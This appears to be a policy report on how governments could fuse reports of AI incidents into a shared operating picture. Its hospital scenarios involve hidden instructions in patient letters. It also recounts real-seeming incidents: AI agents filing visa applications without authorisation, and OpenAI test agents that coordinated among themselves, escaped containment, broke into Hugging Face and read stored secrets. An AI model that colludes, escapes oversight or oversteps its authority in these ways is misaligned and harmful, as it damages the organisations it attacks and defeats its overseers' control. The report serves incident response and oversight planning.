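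The team then looks for other reports of the same event. The model version, the time and the way the fault works are better clues than product names, because the supplier sells Heron 2 under its own product name. The team also needs a rule for what counts as one event. The State Department case could be counted as 20 events (one per application), two (one per month) or one (a single weakness in how Anthropic ran its tests). Listing the 20 applications under one event number records both the amount of activity and the common cause.

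Each entry needs to record when the event happened, when someone discovered it, and when the government heard about it. In the State Department case, the model acted in May and August, Anthropic discovered this in late September, and the department heard about it in early October. An official who saw only the October date might think the model was still filing applications. The team should also give its confidence in each claim separately. On Monday, for example, it can be almost certain that the letters are in the wrong order and still doubt that anyone tampered with them.

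On Tuesday the supplier reports that its filter catches hidden instructions, which seems to contradict the nurse's report. The team asks which version the supplier tested and learns it was the new February update. The hospital still runs last year's March update, so both reports could be right. When the team can't resolve a contradiction this way, the entry can show both accounts with their sources, although some officials would prefer a single authoritative version.

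Other reports differ only in the labels they use. The White House task force that received Anthropic's report called the episode "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. A State Department official said nobody had compromised or hacked the department's systems. Both descriptions fit the facts, because the model used a form open to the public. If an entry recorded only "breach", a cyber agency would look for a vulnerability that doesn't exist.

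After that, the team decides who may see what. Cybersecurity agencies mark documents with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that runs from red, the most restrictive, to clear. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), is labelled "clear", so anyone may pass it on. Classified reports can use a tear line, below which the text may go to a wider audience. An entry might identify, above the line, an informant in a group that sells the trick for jumping the queue. Hospitals would read only the text below it, which would say that the filter in the March update is suspect and that they should install the newer one. Hersman also recommends lowering classification levels automatically after a set time.

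Different readers need different parts of the entry. The hospitals need an instruction, the cyber agency needs copies of the letters, and the health minister may need one sentence. IAPS proposes dedicated channels at several classification levels for sending such information to industry and the chief AI officers of federal agencies.

The last step is correction. Suppose the hospital finds on Thursday that a clerk moved the letters by hand. The team withdraws the nurse's suspicion, reassesses every entry that relied on it, and tells everyone who received the earlier version. It keeps that version on file so that an investigator can later see what officials knew on Tuesday.

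### What an entry contains

By Wednesday, before the clerk's explanation, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 318, version 3 |
| Suspected event | Hidden text in letters moves patients up the queue |
| Model and version | Heron 2, March update |
| Times | Began: unknown. Noticed and reported: 1 March. Last checked: 3 March, 4 p.m. |
| Reports and their origins | Nurse, who saw the queue; newspaper, which relied on the nurse |
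| Probability | 36% |
| Cause of the wrong order | Unknown; tampering, model error or staff error |
| Disputed points | Whether the filter works in the March update |
| Patients delayed | None at 12 hospitals; unknown at 28 |
| Handling | Hospital's name: health ministry only. The rest: all forty hospitals |
| Owner and next check | Health team; 4 March, 9 a.m. |

"None" means somebody looked properly and found nothing, while "unknown" means nobody has looked, or somebody looked and couldn't tell. Staff at the twelve hospitals where a nurse reads every referral can establish that no patient waited too long, but nobody knows whether any did at the other twenty-eight. If the team left those twenty-eight blank, or a spreadsheet turned the blanks into zeros, a minister would conclude that no patients had suffered, even though delays are most likely at those hospitals.

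The reporting form also has to allow "unknown" as a cause. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, and so compromises the operator's controls. An agent that a criminal has hijacked falls outside this definition. But in the first hours, nobody may know whether an agent acted on its own, and a form that forces the sender to choose would add guesses to the picture.

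### Counting one report twice

In the example, the newspaper reports on Tuesday that patients are cheating the hospital's queue, so the team now has two reports of tampering. How much more confident the team should be depends on where the newspaper got its story.

Suppose that one in ten suspicions of this kind turns out to be right, so the probability before any report (the prior) is 10%. Suppose also that each report is five times likelier if the tampering happened than if it didn't. The calculation is easiest with odds:

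new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the report is if the event happened

A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The nurse's report raises them to 5 to 9, or about 36% (5/14). If the newspaper has separate evidence from another hospital, the odds rise to 25 to 9, or about 74% (25/34). But if its reporter only talked to the nurse, the probability stays at about 36%.

Copies can quickly produce false certainty. If two more newspapers repeated the story and the team treated all four reports as independent, it would calculate about a 99% probability of tampering from one nurse's suspicion. Many reports are partly independent. For example, a reporter might have talked to the nurse and also to a clerk elsewhere who had heard rumours. If the article were then only twice as likely to appear with tampering as without it, the probability of tampering would be about 53%.

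To avoid double counting, the team has to trace each report back to the person or computer log that first recorded the event. This is harder with secret reports, because two agencies may each hide the identity of the same informant, and a third agency that reads both reports can't tell that they come from one person. The agencies could use the same code number for each source, so readers would see that both reports came from source 12 without learning who that is.

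Official reports can also come from the same source. If Britain and the United States each warned about a model because its developer had briefed both, a hospital might count the warnings as two separate pieces of evidence. The fact that both governments found the briefing credible would be some evidence, but much weaker than two separate investigations.

### Bodies that do part of the work

Several bodies already do some fusion, or could. The table shows their position in December 2026.

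| Body | Status | Inputs | Users | Legal powers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre (UK) | Operating since October 2026 | Secret and public information | Government | No new powers over companies announced | May leave out accidents |
| Treasury-led clearinghouse (US) | Operating since July 2026 | Software flaws | AI developers and essential services | None to compel; voluntary | Covers only software flaws |
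| CAISI (US) | Operating | Models and test results from developers | Agencies and developers | No authority in statute; voluntary agreements | Little access to internal models |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Operating; reporting process announced | Developers' incident reports | White House and agencies | Calls reporting mandatory; no stated penalties | No finished process |
| Director of National Intelligence's office as fusion point (US) | Proposed by IAPS | Intelligence, plus company reports through CAISI | Cyber defenders, agencies and industry | Authority over intelligence work, not AI companies | Secrecy |
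| AI Threat Fusion Center (US) | Proposed by Hersman | Intelligence and companies' reports of misuse | Security agencies and AI companies | Would need new legal protections | Few company staff could see the secret material |
| AI Office (EU) | Operating | Serious-incident reports and notices of large models | Commission and national authorities | Can demand information and enforce the AI Act | Little access to intelligence |
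| ENISA (EU) | Operating | Public information and member states' reports | EU institutions and member states | None over AI developers | Covers only cybersecurity |

The job of Britain's new centre most closely resembles fusion. Constantin reports that it sits inside MI5 and draws on experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. MI5 already has similar centres for terrorism and threats from hostile states. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that the centre will produce "all-source" assessments, which combine every kind of available information. McCallum, MI5's head, hopes they will "separate the bluster from the realities".

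A centre for threats might reasonably ignore the forty hospitals if no attacker caused Heron 2 to fail. Other British bodies may fill this gap. The Cabinet Office announced that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and that a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce was leading the wider effort. The announcement doesn't specify which of them would keep a joint record.

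The American clearinghouse has a narrower job. Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register, directs it to coordinate the search for software flaws, check the flaws that participants report, and decide which to repair first. This includes the matching step of fusion, so if two companies' models find the same flaw in the same hospital software, the clearinghouse can merge the findings and coordinate a single repair. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the clearinghouse includes developers of open-source models, but the White House cyber director did not say which developers had joined. The clearinghouse would have had no obvious reason to record the visa applications, because the model filled in a public form without exploiting a flaw.

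CAISI has the technical staff to understand such a case, but IAPS notes that it lacks the legal authority and money its mission requires, and asks Congress to give it at least $84 million a year. The October practices use a new name for CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's current term for advanced AI). NIST, which CAISI is part of, has acknowledged fairly directly that the procedure isn't finished. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the sharing of incident information and clearer responsibilities for developers and users as areas for future work.

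In the EU, the AI Office has the strongest powers to obtain information from developers, but it uses them mainly to enforce the AI Act. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has more experience combining information from different sources, since it compiles regular situation reports on cyber threats. The EU's Intelligence and Situation Centre also writes assessments, but it depends on what national intelligence services choose to send. As far as the public record shows, none of the three has the job of producing a joint picture of AI.

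### The June memorandum and the October task force

Three days after Executive Order 14409, President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. The partners may share threat intelligence and test models together. The memorandum also directed the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI.

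These provisions could feed a common operating picture, but the published text does not assign anyone to compile it. Agencies must coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable". A classified annex was due by early September, so the government may have assigned the job in secret. Hersman saw the 120-day task as an opportunity to set up her fusion centre. The deadline for that task passed on 3 October, and no such centre had been made public by December.

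The memorandum also requires the national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would give officials early notice of version changes, at least for those systems. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can make temporary exceptions, including for sharing threat intelligence. A dispute like the one with Anthropic in March therefore needn't close a channel for warnings.

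In October the White House added its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI. After hearing from Anthropic, the task force announced that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". It did not say what would happen to a company that failed to do so. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on AI risks in cybersecurity, biology and the control of models.

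At the same meeting, according to Hoefer, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process for companies to report incidents. The next day NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices, the ninth of which is "Notify Government". A company could now reasonably be unsure whether it has to report incidents, and to whom.

### Who should compile the picture?

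An intelligence agency can combine companies' reports with secret information about who is trying to misuse their models, and it already has secure buildings and computers and staff with clearances. IAPS therefore considers the Director of National Intelligence's office the natural place to collect classified threat intelligence. The current director, Jay Clayton, is also the White House's AI czar and already deals with companies about incidents, so part of what IAPS proposes may be happening without a formal decision.

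Secrecy limits who can read the result. Hersman expects clearances for company staff to remain slow and limited to US citizens, and thinks it unrealistic to spread sensitive information widely inside AI companies. A hospital's security chief faces similar limits on access. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, because the people who know most about a hospital's software can't check an entry they aren't allowed to see.

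A technical institute could publish more, and its staff would be better at judging whether a test result is meaningful. CNAS wants CAISI to become the lead agency on AI risks across the federal government. But an institute that only tests models would not know if a terrorist group had been asking one about pathogens. It may also have trouble getting answers from larger agencies, because CAISI can ask the Pentagon which systems run on a faulty model but can't order it to reply.

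Hersman's centre would be partly independent. Government and companies would govern it together, and it would stay separate from foreign intelligence collection and domestic law enforcement. She models its legal authority and protection of personal data on those of the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines American agencies' information on terrorism. Companies would send the centre suspicious patterns of use, risky prompts and answers, and findings about what their models can do, but no identifiable user logs or trade secrets. In return, they would get intelligence to help them design safeguards. She would start with biological risks.

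Joint governance would give companies a reason to take part, but it would also create a conflict of interest, because a company could try to soften assessments of its own model. To prevent this, the centre could let companies help set the rules for sharing but leave individual assessments to analysts who don't work for them. The centre would still need classified computers and access to intelligence, so it could not be fully independent of the agencies.

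The division of labour in the IAPS proposal seems the most practical for the United States. CAISI would contribute what it learns from companies and outside testers, and the intelligence office would combine this with secret information and pass warnings to the agencies that defend networks. To serve hospitals, CAISI should also keep an unclassified version, without waiting for the secret one. Both versions would need the same entry numbers so that officials could tell when two accounts describe the same event.

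### Firewalls from regulators and police

Whoever compiles the picture, companies will report less if they think regulators or police will use their reports against them. Hersman proposes firewalls against punitive use and protection from liability for companies that share in good faith. American aviation has long had something similar. Pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish them. The main exceptions are accidents and crimes.

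Some existing laws discourage sharing even when nobody has done anything wrong. A laboratory that discovers its model can help with weapons work may break export-control rules by describing the discovery to the wrong person. Hersman points out that staying silent can then be safer. Competing companies that pool information may also face antitrust questions. She suggests that they send anonymised data to the centre rather than to each other, and says that Congress may have to change the export rules.

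A good firewall would protect the report but not the facts in it. Suppose Heron 4's developer tells a fusion centre that the model has escaped from a test. The centre could not give the report to a regulator that wants to fine the developer, but the regulator could still use its own powers to demand the company's logs. If the firewall also covered the facts, a company could make itself immune from fines by reporting every violation. The rules would also need an exception for immediate danger, so that the centre could call the police if a report revealed a planned attack on a water company.

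The current American arrangement does not clearly separate reporting from law enforcement. The head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force. In the statement that made reporting mandatory, the task force told companies to "fully cooperate with federal and state law enforcement authorities". This is a reasonable demand after a crime, but it gives a company's lawyers a reason to delay reporting while they work out whether a crime occurred.

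The task force seems to have noticed the problem. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes the task force urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. This is weaker than a legal guarantee and might not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. *Clarifying Legal Protection for AI Agent Incident Reports* (Schlangen, 2026) offers the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice three worked examples to clarify the existing protection. Officials could publish such guidance without waiting for a new fusion centre, and companies would know before the next incident what they could safely report.

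## How would officials use the picture between emergencies?

On most days, when there is no AI emergency, officials would use a common operating picture for ordinary decisions, such as which servers to repair first and which contracts to change. Suppose a developer decides in spring 2027 to release Heron 4, the hypothetical hacking model that only the developer's staff have used so far.

### Notice and testing

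On Monday, 5 April, the developer tells the national fusion team that it will release Heron 4 to 40 organisations that defend networks on 19 April and to the public on 3 May. Government testers get access immediately. The United States has a voluntary framework for such early testing, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had not published it.

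The team changes Heron 4's entry from "internal" to "release planned" and asks the developer every week to confirm the dates, because release dates can change. For example, on 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could delay it further if he was not satisfied by January.

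The testers have two weeks to find out whether Heron 4 can break into the kinds of systems that essential services run. It gets into four of ten practice hospital networks, each time through the same type of old remote-access server. The team searches its records and finds that nine of the forty hospitals with the Heron 2 booking system still use that type of server.

This works only if the agency that advises hospitals gets the model or the results in time. According to Axios, the NSA was already testing Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026). CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, reportedly got full access only in June, about nine weeks after Anthropic announced the model, and still lacked clear guidance from the White House (DiMolfetta, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026).

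Test results can also stay inside the government. By November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A fusion team would therefore have to write its own version of the results for hospitals.

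### Briefing the people at risk

In the second week the team briefs the exposed sectors. American officials briefed banks quickly in 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent convened the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Small Wars Journal (2026) dates the meeting to 7 April and reports that Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell took part.

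Developers also brief officials. Later that month OpenAI demonstrated its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to about 50 federal cyber defenders, and it also briefed state governments and Five Eyes allies. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that both companies had briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee.

A developer is the best source on what its model can do, but it doesn't know which hospitals run the vulnerable server, and some of its audience are potential customers. The fusion team can identify those hospitals. It calls the nine hospitals, tells them what to repair and by when, and sends the other thirty-one a written notice.

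The team also has to suggest who should get Heron 4 early. Anthropic offered Mythos to around 40 companies and organisations, including at least two in the federal government. OpenAI released one version of its cyber model more widely, with strong safeguards, and gave vetted defenders a more permissive one. An OpenAI executive said this approach would let local water utilities use such tools. In November the company announced a successor for finding and patching flaws (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*). Early access does little for a hospital that has nobody to act on the findings, so the team might do better to nominate the company that maintains the software for all forty hospitals.

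### What to repair first

On 19 April the selected defenders start using Heron 4 and soon find more flaws than they can fix. British officials have had some practice with this. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly hackathons in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to scan public government code. The teams produced 407 findings at a cost of £13,000 in model charges, or about £32 each, excluding staff time. The organisations fixed all the critical ones, and other defences already covered some of the rest.

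The teams in that pilot and a second one found and fixed over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office. The total is a poor measure of how much safer the systems became, since one flaw that lets an outsider run code on a government server matters more than hundreds of minor ones. The teams learned that AI agents produce possible findings far faster than people can check them. One team passed each finding through six AI stages set up to challenge one another, and a person still checked every line. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI also tried frontier models on its own systems.

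In June 2026, CISA issued a directive on which security flaws US federal agencies must patch first (CISA, 2026). It sorts flaws by whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of those that attackers already exploit, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether the attacker would gain partial or total control. According to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*, agencies get three days if attackers already exploit a flaw in an internet-facing system, can automate the attack and would gain at least partial control. If attackers can't automate it and would gain only partial control, agencies get up to two weeks.

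At one agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws needed repair within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. It is less clear whether agencies with few experts can sort the flaws correctly and meet the deadline. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timetable. In the most serious cases, they must also check whether an intruder is already in the system, because a patch doesn't usually remove an intruder.

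A capability test can change a repair deadline by changing the answer to the question about automation. Suppose attackers already exploit a flaw in the hospitals' remote-access server, but doing so takes a skilled person working by hand. If testers find that Heron 4 can carry out every step, the deadline under a rule like CISA's falls from two weeks to three days, even though the server hasn't changed. A hospital that can't repair the server that quickly could disconnect it from the internet. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that disconnecting it can also change the deadline.

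Some machines will take months to replace, so the team needs a later deadline for them. AISI found that in mid-2026 the open-weight model best at hacking was four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from six to ten months in 2025. If this gap holds, an open-weight equivalent of Heron 4 could appear between September and December 2027. The team therefore asks hospitals to replace their remaining old machines by the end of August.

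### Buying and reviewing

In the last week of April, the supplier of the hospitals' booking system announces that it will replace Heron 2 with Heron 4 under the same product name. The health ministry hears about this only because its contract requires notice of model changes. The ministry's procurement office refuses the upgrade until the supplier cuts the booking system off from the rest of each hospital's network. The upgrade will then start at the twelve hospitals where a nurse reads every referral and would notice mistakes.

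CISA's directive shows how a judgement about threats can affect contracts. It binds contractors only if their contracts say so, and it tells agencies to review those contracts. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that sets security rules for cloud services sold to federal agencies, responded within a week. It will make matching rules mandatory by 7 December, about six months after the directive.

Heron 4 goes on public sale on 3 May, and the team compares the picture with the one from 5 April. Seven of the nine hospitals have replaced the server, and the other two have disconnected it. The team had also forecast that misuse reports would double within a week of release, and it records whether they did so that it can tell whether to rely on its forecasts next time.

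### Who reads what

No government has published a reading schedule for a picture of AI. A reasonable one might be:

| How often | Product | Readers | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Changed entries and sorted alerts | Duty analysts and network defenders | What to investigate or repair today |
| Weekly | Two-page assessment of new models, near misses and exposed sectors | Security chiefs in ministries and regulators | Whom to brief and what to test next |
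| Quarterly | Review of trends, dependence and past forecasts | Ministers, procurement and budget officials | Which contracts to change, where to spend money and which triggers to revise |

A minister who read the daily report would mostly see false alarms. Even a daily report can contain old data. CISA, for example, requires agencies to confirm their lists of internet-facing systems only once a quarter.

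### Ninety real alerts and ten thousand false ones

Once Heron 4 is public, companies that run agents on it start sending alerts to the team. Suppose these agents have 10 million sessions in a week, and one session in 100,000 involves something serious, such as an agent breaking into another company's system. A detector that catches 90% of those 100 serious sessions produces 90 true alerts. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions, it produces about 10,000 false alerts, so fewer than 1% of the alerts are real.

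At ten minutes per alert, checking them all would take about 1,700 hours, or a week's work for 42 people. A detector that caught all 100 serious sessions would barely help, because the 10,000 false alerts would remain. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, because only about 1,000 false alerts would remain.

A second, slower check could examine different evidence, such as logs from the system the agent contacted. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones, 81 true and 200 false alerts remain, which is little more than one analyst's weekly workload. But the two checks together miss 19 of the 100 serious sessions, compared with 10 for the detector alone.

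Analysts could also use the deployment records to sort alerts. Suppose only 500,000 of the sessions involve agents with permission to change important records or spend money, and these sessions include 80 of the 100 serious ones. The detector would produce 72 true and 500 false alerts in this group, so about one in eight would be real. They could start with those alerts and check a random sample of the rest.

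Reports from companies need sorting as well. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed that a government coordinator receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass the important ones to agencies that can act on them. They warned that companies afraid of liability might report too much and overwhelm the recipients, citing the difficulties of the CyberTipline, an American service that receives reports of child sexual abuse material. They recommended that developers and agencies agree on common terms for reporting and sorting, preferably modelled on an existing scheme for software flaws.

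### Should a trigger set off a fixed response?

IAPS wants US intelligence officials to develop indicators that show when AI capabilities are approaching a level that raises national security concerns, and to tie them to defined responses, such as stronger export controls or more investment in automated defence. The best argument for this is that officials can agree on a response while they are calm. If they wait until a model reaches the threshold, they may spend weeks arguing about what that means, and those who would lose from a response will have a reason to prolong the argument.

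In their report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off responses automatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts disagree about what it means when a model crosses one, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. They consider indicators useful because they structure regular assessment and give officials a shared vocabulary.

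They also point out that AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated difficult benchmarks without any single milestone changing policy dramatically. Perhaps the milestones were poor guides to danger, in which case automatic responses would have been a mistake. Or perhaps governments ignored good warnings, which advance commitments are meant to prevent.

Chance can also trigger an automatic response. Suppose a model is automatically banned in hospitals if it breaks into at least three of ten practice hospital networks. A model that succeeds against only a fifth of such networks on average would still reach three about 32% of the time. Officials would therefore sometimes ban a model that was below the intended threshold, and take a useful tool away from the hospitals' own defenders.

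The middle course is a trigger that requires a review. When Heron 4 breaks into four of the ten networks, a named official has five working days to choose a response and record her reasons. She can order more tests, brief the hospitals or restrict the model. If she does nothing, a precaution agreed in advance takes effect, such as a ban on suppliers installing Heron 4 in hospital systems. Without such a default, busy officials could let every review lapse.

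Both proposals would have certain events prompt a review. Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessing plans, and IAPS proposes an emergency council that would assess the threat once a threshold is crossed. Automatic responses still make sense where the facts are easy to check and a mistake does little harm. CISA's three-day deadline mostly fits this description, because repairing a server in an unnecessary rush wastes only some staff time. Export controls can shut companies out of a market and annoy allies, so a review seems clearly better for them.

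### A weekly council

Someone also has to consider signals too weak to reach any trigger. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes an AI risks council that would meet weekly. It would bring together technical leaders from the main American AI companies and the government's top intelligence and security officials. They would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of open-weight and foreign models, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation is and what to do if it is true.

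Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the most plausible scenarios, the evidence for and against them, the main gaps and concrete steps. It would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or raise the gravest risks with the president. Easterly thinks this needs no new agency or law. She cites the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA built under her leadership, as proof that fierce competitors will share sensitive information when the government convenes them. But she says the collaborative lacked a regular schedule and consequences.

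Her main argument comes from the months before the attacks of 11 September 2001, when agencies held several warnings but nobody combined them in time. She finds the same pattern before the Challenger explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown. Her examples are all disasters, so they leave out similar warnings that came to nothing. A council that looked for the most dangerous explanation every week would produce 52 alarming assessments a year, and the White House official might soon stop reading them carefully. The council could reduce this risk by giving each scenario a probability and checking its record every quarter.

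The White House's existing task force on advanced AI shares some features with Easterly's proposal. Gold reports that the task force will consult frontier developers throughout its work. But it has 120 days to answer broad policy questions, whereas Easterly wants a permanent routine.

A weekly meeting would suit near misses, which officials need time to compare, but it would be too slow for an attack in progress. According to Easterly, OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions inside Hugging Face's systems in July before the company contained them, and OpenAI did not realise for several days that its agents were responsible.

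## What would a shared picture change during an AI incident?

During an attack, responders need some facts within minutes. Suppose that at 2 a.m. on Saturday, 15 May 2027, a hospital's security software detects an AI agent changing staff passwords. The agent belongs to a company that maintains the hospital's databases, and it runs on Heron 4, a model that went on sale twelve days earlier. Nobody at the hospital knows whether the agent has made a mistake or a criminal has hijacked it.

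### What responders need at each stage

The hospital and the national fusion team need different entries in the common operating picture as the response proceeds.

| Stage | What responders need to know | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether this is normal behaviour for the agent | Its permissions, and near misses with the same model |
| Notification | Whom to call at 2 a.m. | Night contacts at the maintenance company and the developer |
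| Judging severity | Who else could be affected | Other hospitals that use the same agent |
| Containment | Who can stop the agent, and what stops with it | Services that depend on the agent |
| Recovery | What the agent changed or left behind | Accounts, passwords and copies found so far |
| Review | Who knew what, and when | Every earlier version of the entry |

Missing information probably does the most harm during containment. The maintenance company can stop its own agents. Heron 4's developer can stop every agent that runs on the model, including those that other hospitals use for defence. Suppose the picture lists 14 hospitals with the same maintenance agent, and what the agent does at each. At 11 of them it only tidies old records, so the company can stop it at once. At the other three it also sends test results to the wards, and staff need ten minutes to arrange for results to be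 phoned through instead. If the picture didn't show this difference, an official would have to either cut off the test results without warning or leave the agent running at all 14 hospitals.

### How serious is it?

In their RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Experts did not agree on which capabilities could lead to this or what the best warning signs were.

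Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and detection criteria. They also want developers to write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare ways to contain a model quickly. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. The report came out a year before the break-in at Hugging Face.

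Since then Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists four criteria: how much more the jailbreak lets users do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others can find it. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*.

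The result depends on how officials combine the four criteria. Suppose a one-sentence jailbreak, already circulating online, gets Heron 4 to find flaws that a free model also finds. This jailbreak scores high for ease and availability but gives attackers nothing new. Another jailbreak takes an expert a month to develop and lets her break into power companies. If officials averaged the four scores, the two jailbreaks might get the same result. Capability gain should probably cap the overall score, because a jailbreak that adds no new capability adds little danger, however easy it is to use.

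The jailbreak scale doesn't fit an agent that escapes without anyone tricking it. OpenAI is developing severity levels for these cases based on what its agents do, such as trying to get past a boundary, coordinating without permission or getting round another organisation's security. The most severe alerts already page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

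A government scale would have to rate incidents before anyone knows how much damage they will do. At 2 a.m. the hospital can't know how many patients will be harmed, but it may be able to find out whether the agent is still running, whether anyone can stop it and whether it has reached a second organisation. A duty officer could set a provisional level from those facts.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

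In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The company meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups.

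The timeline below comes mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The account of what the victim knew on 16 July comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet | An OpenAI team sees some of this |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
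| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over a shared software server | Incident responders; their leaders don't realise how important the messages are |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after repairs | OpenAI |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face notices early in the week of 13 July; OpenAI doesn't |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, which it has reported to the police | Hugging Face knows that AI agents did it, but not which model they used |
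| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is safe | Neither company knows that OpenAI's agents are responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | OpenAI knows only about an attack on its own systems |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence | Both know |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | Everyone |

The companies made the connection almost by accident. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face so it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because an intruder had taken them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that appeared in OpenAI's investigation.

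Even the dates took time to establish. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August, puts the company's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's report does.

The decision to resume the tests on 7 July was the one most worth changing. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but agents found another way out within about a day. If the May sighting, the June alert and the July takeover had been recorded in one entry, leaders would have known that agents had been communicating for weeks and had already got out once. They might then have kept the tests paused until they removed the shared server. A shared picture within OpenAI would have been enough for this. A government picture would have helped only if OpenAI had reported near misses, which no law clearly required.

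A shared picture could also have sped up the identification of the attacker. Suppose that on 16 July the police had passed Hugging Face's evidence to a fusion team, and the team had sent the server name to the main AI developers. If Hugging Face had already found that name, OpenAI could have recognised its own server that day. This would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, because the agents' last known actions there were on 13 July. But OpenAI's tests were still running, and on 19 July agents took over more of its systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Stopping the tests two days earlier would probably have prevented that.

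A common operating picture could also record which AI developers will lift their models' safeguards for a verified victim of an attack, and whom to call at a weekend. Few people would have thought to include this, but Hugging Face needed it. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, the safeguards blocked their requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers and did in hours what would usually take days.

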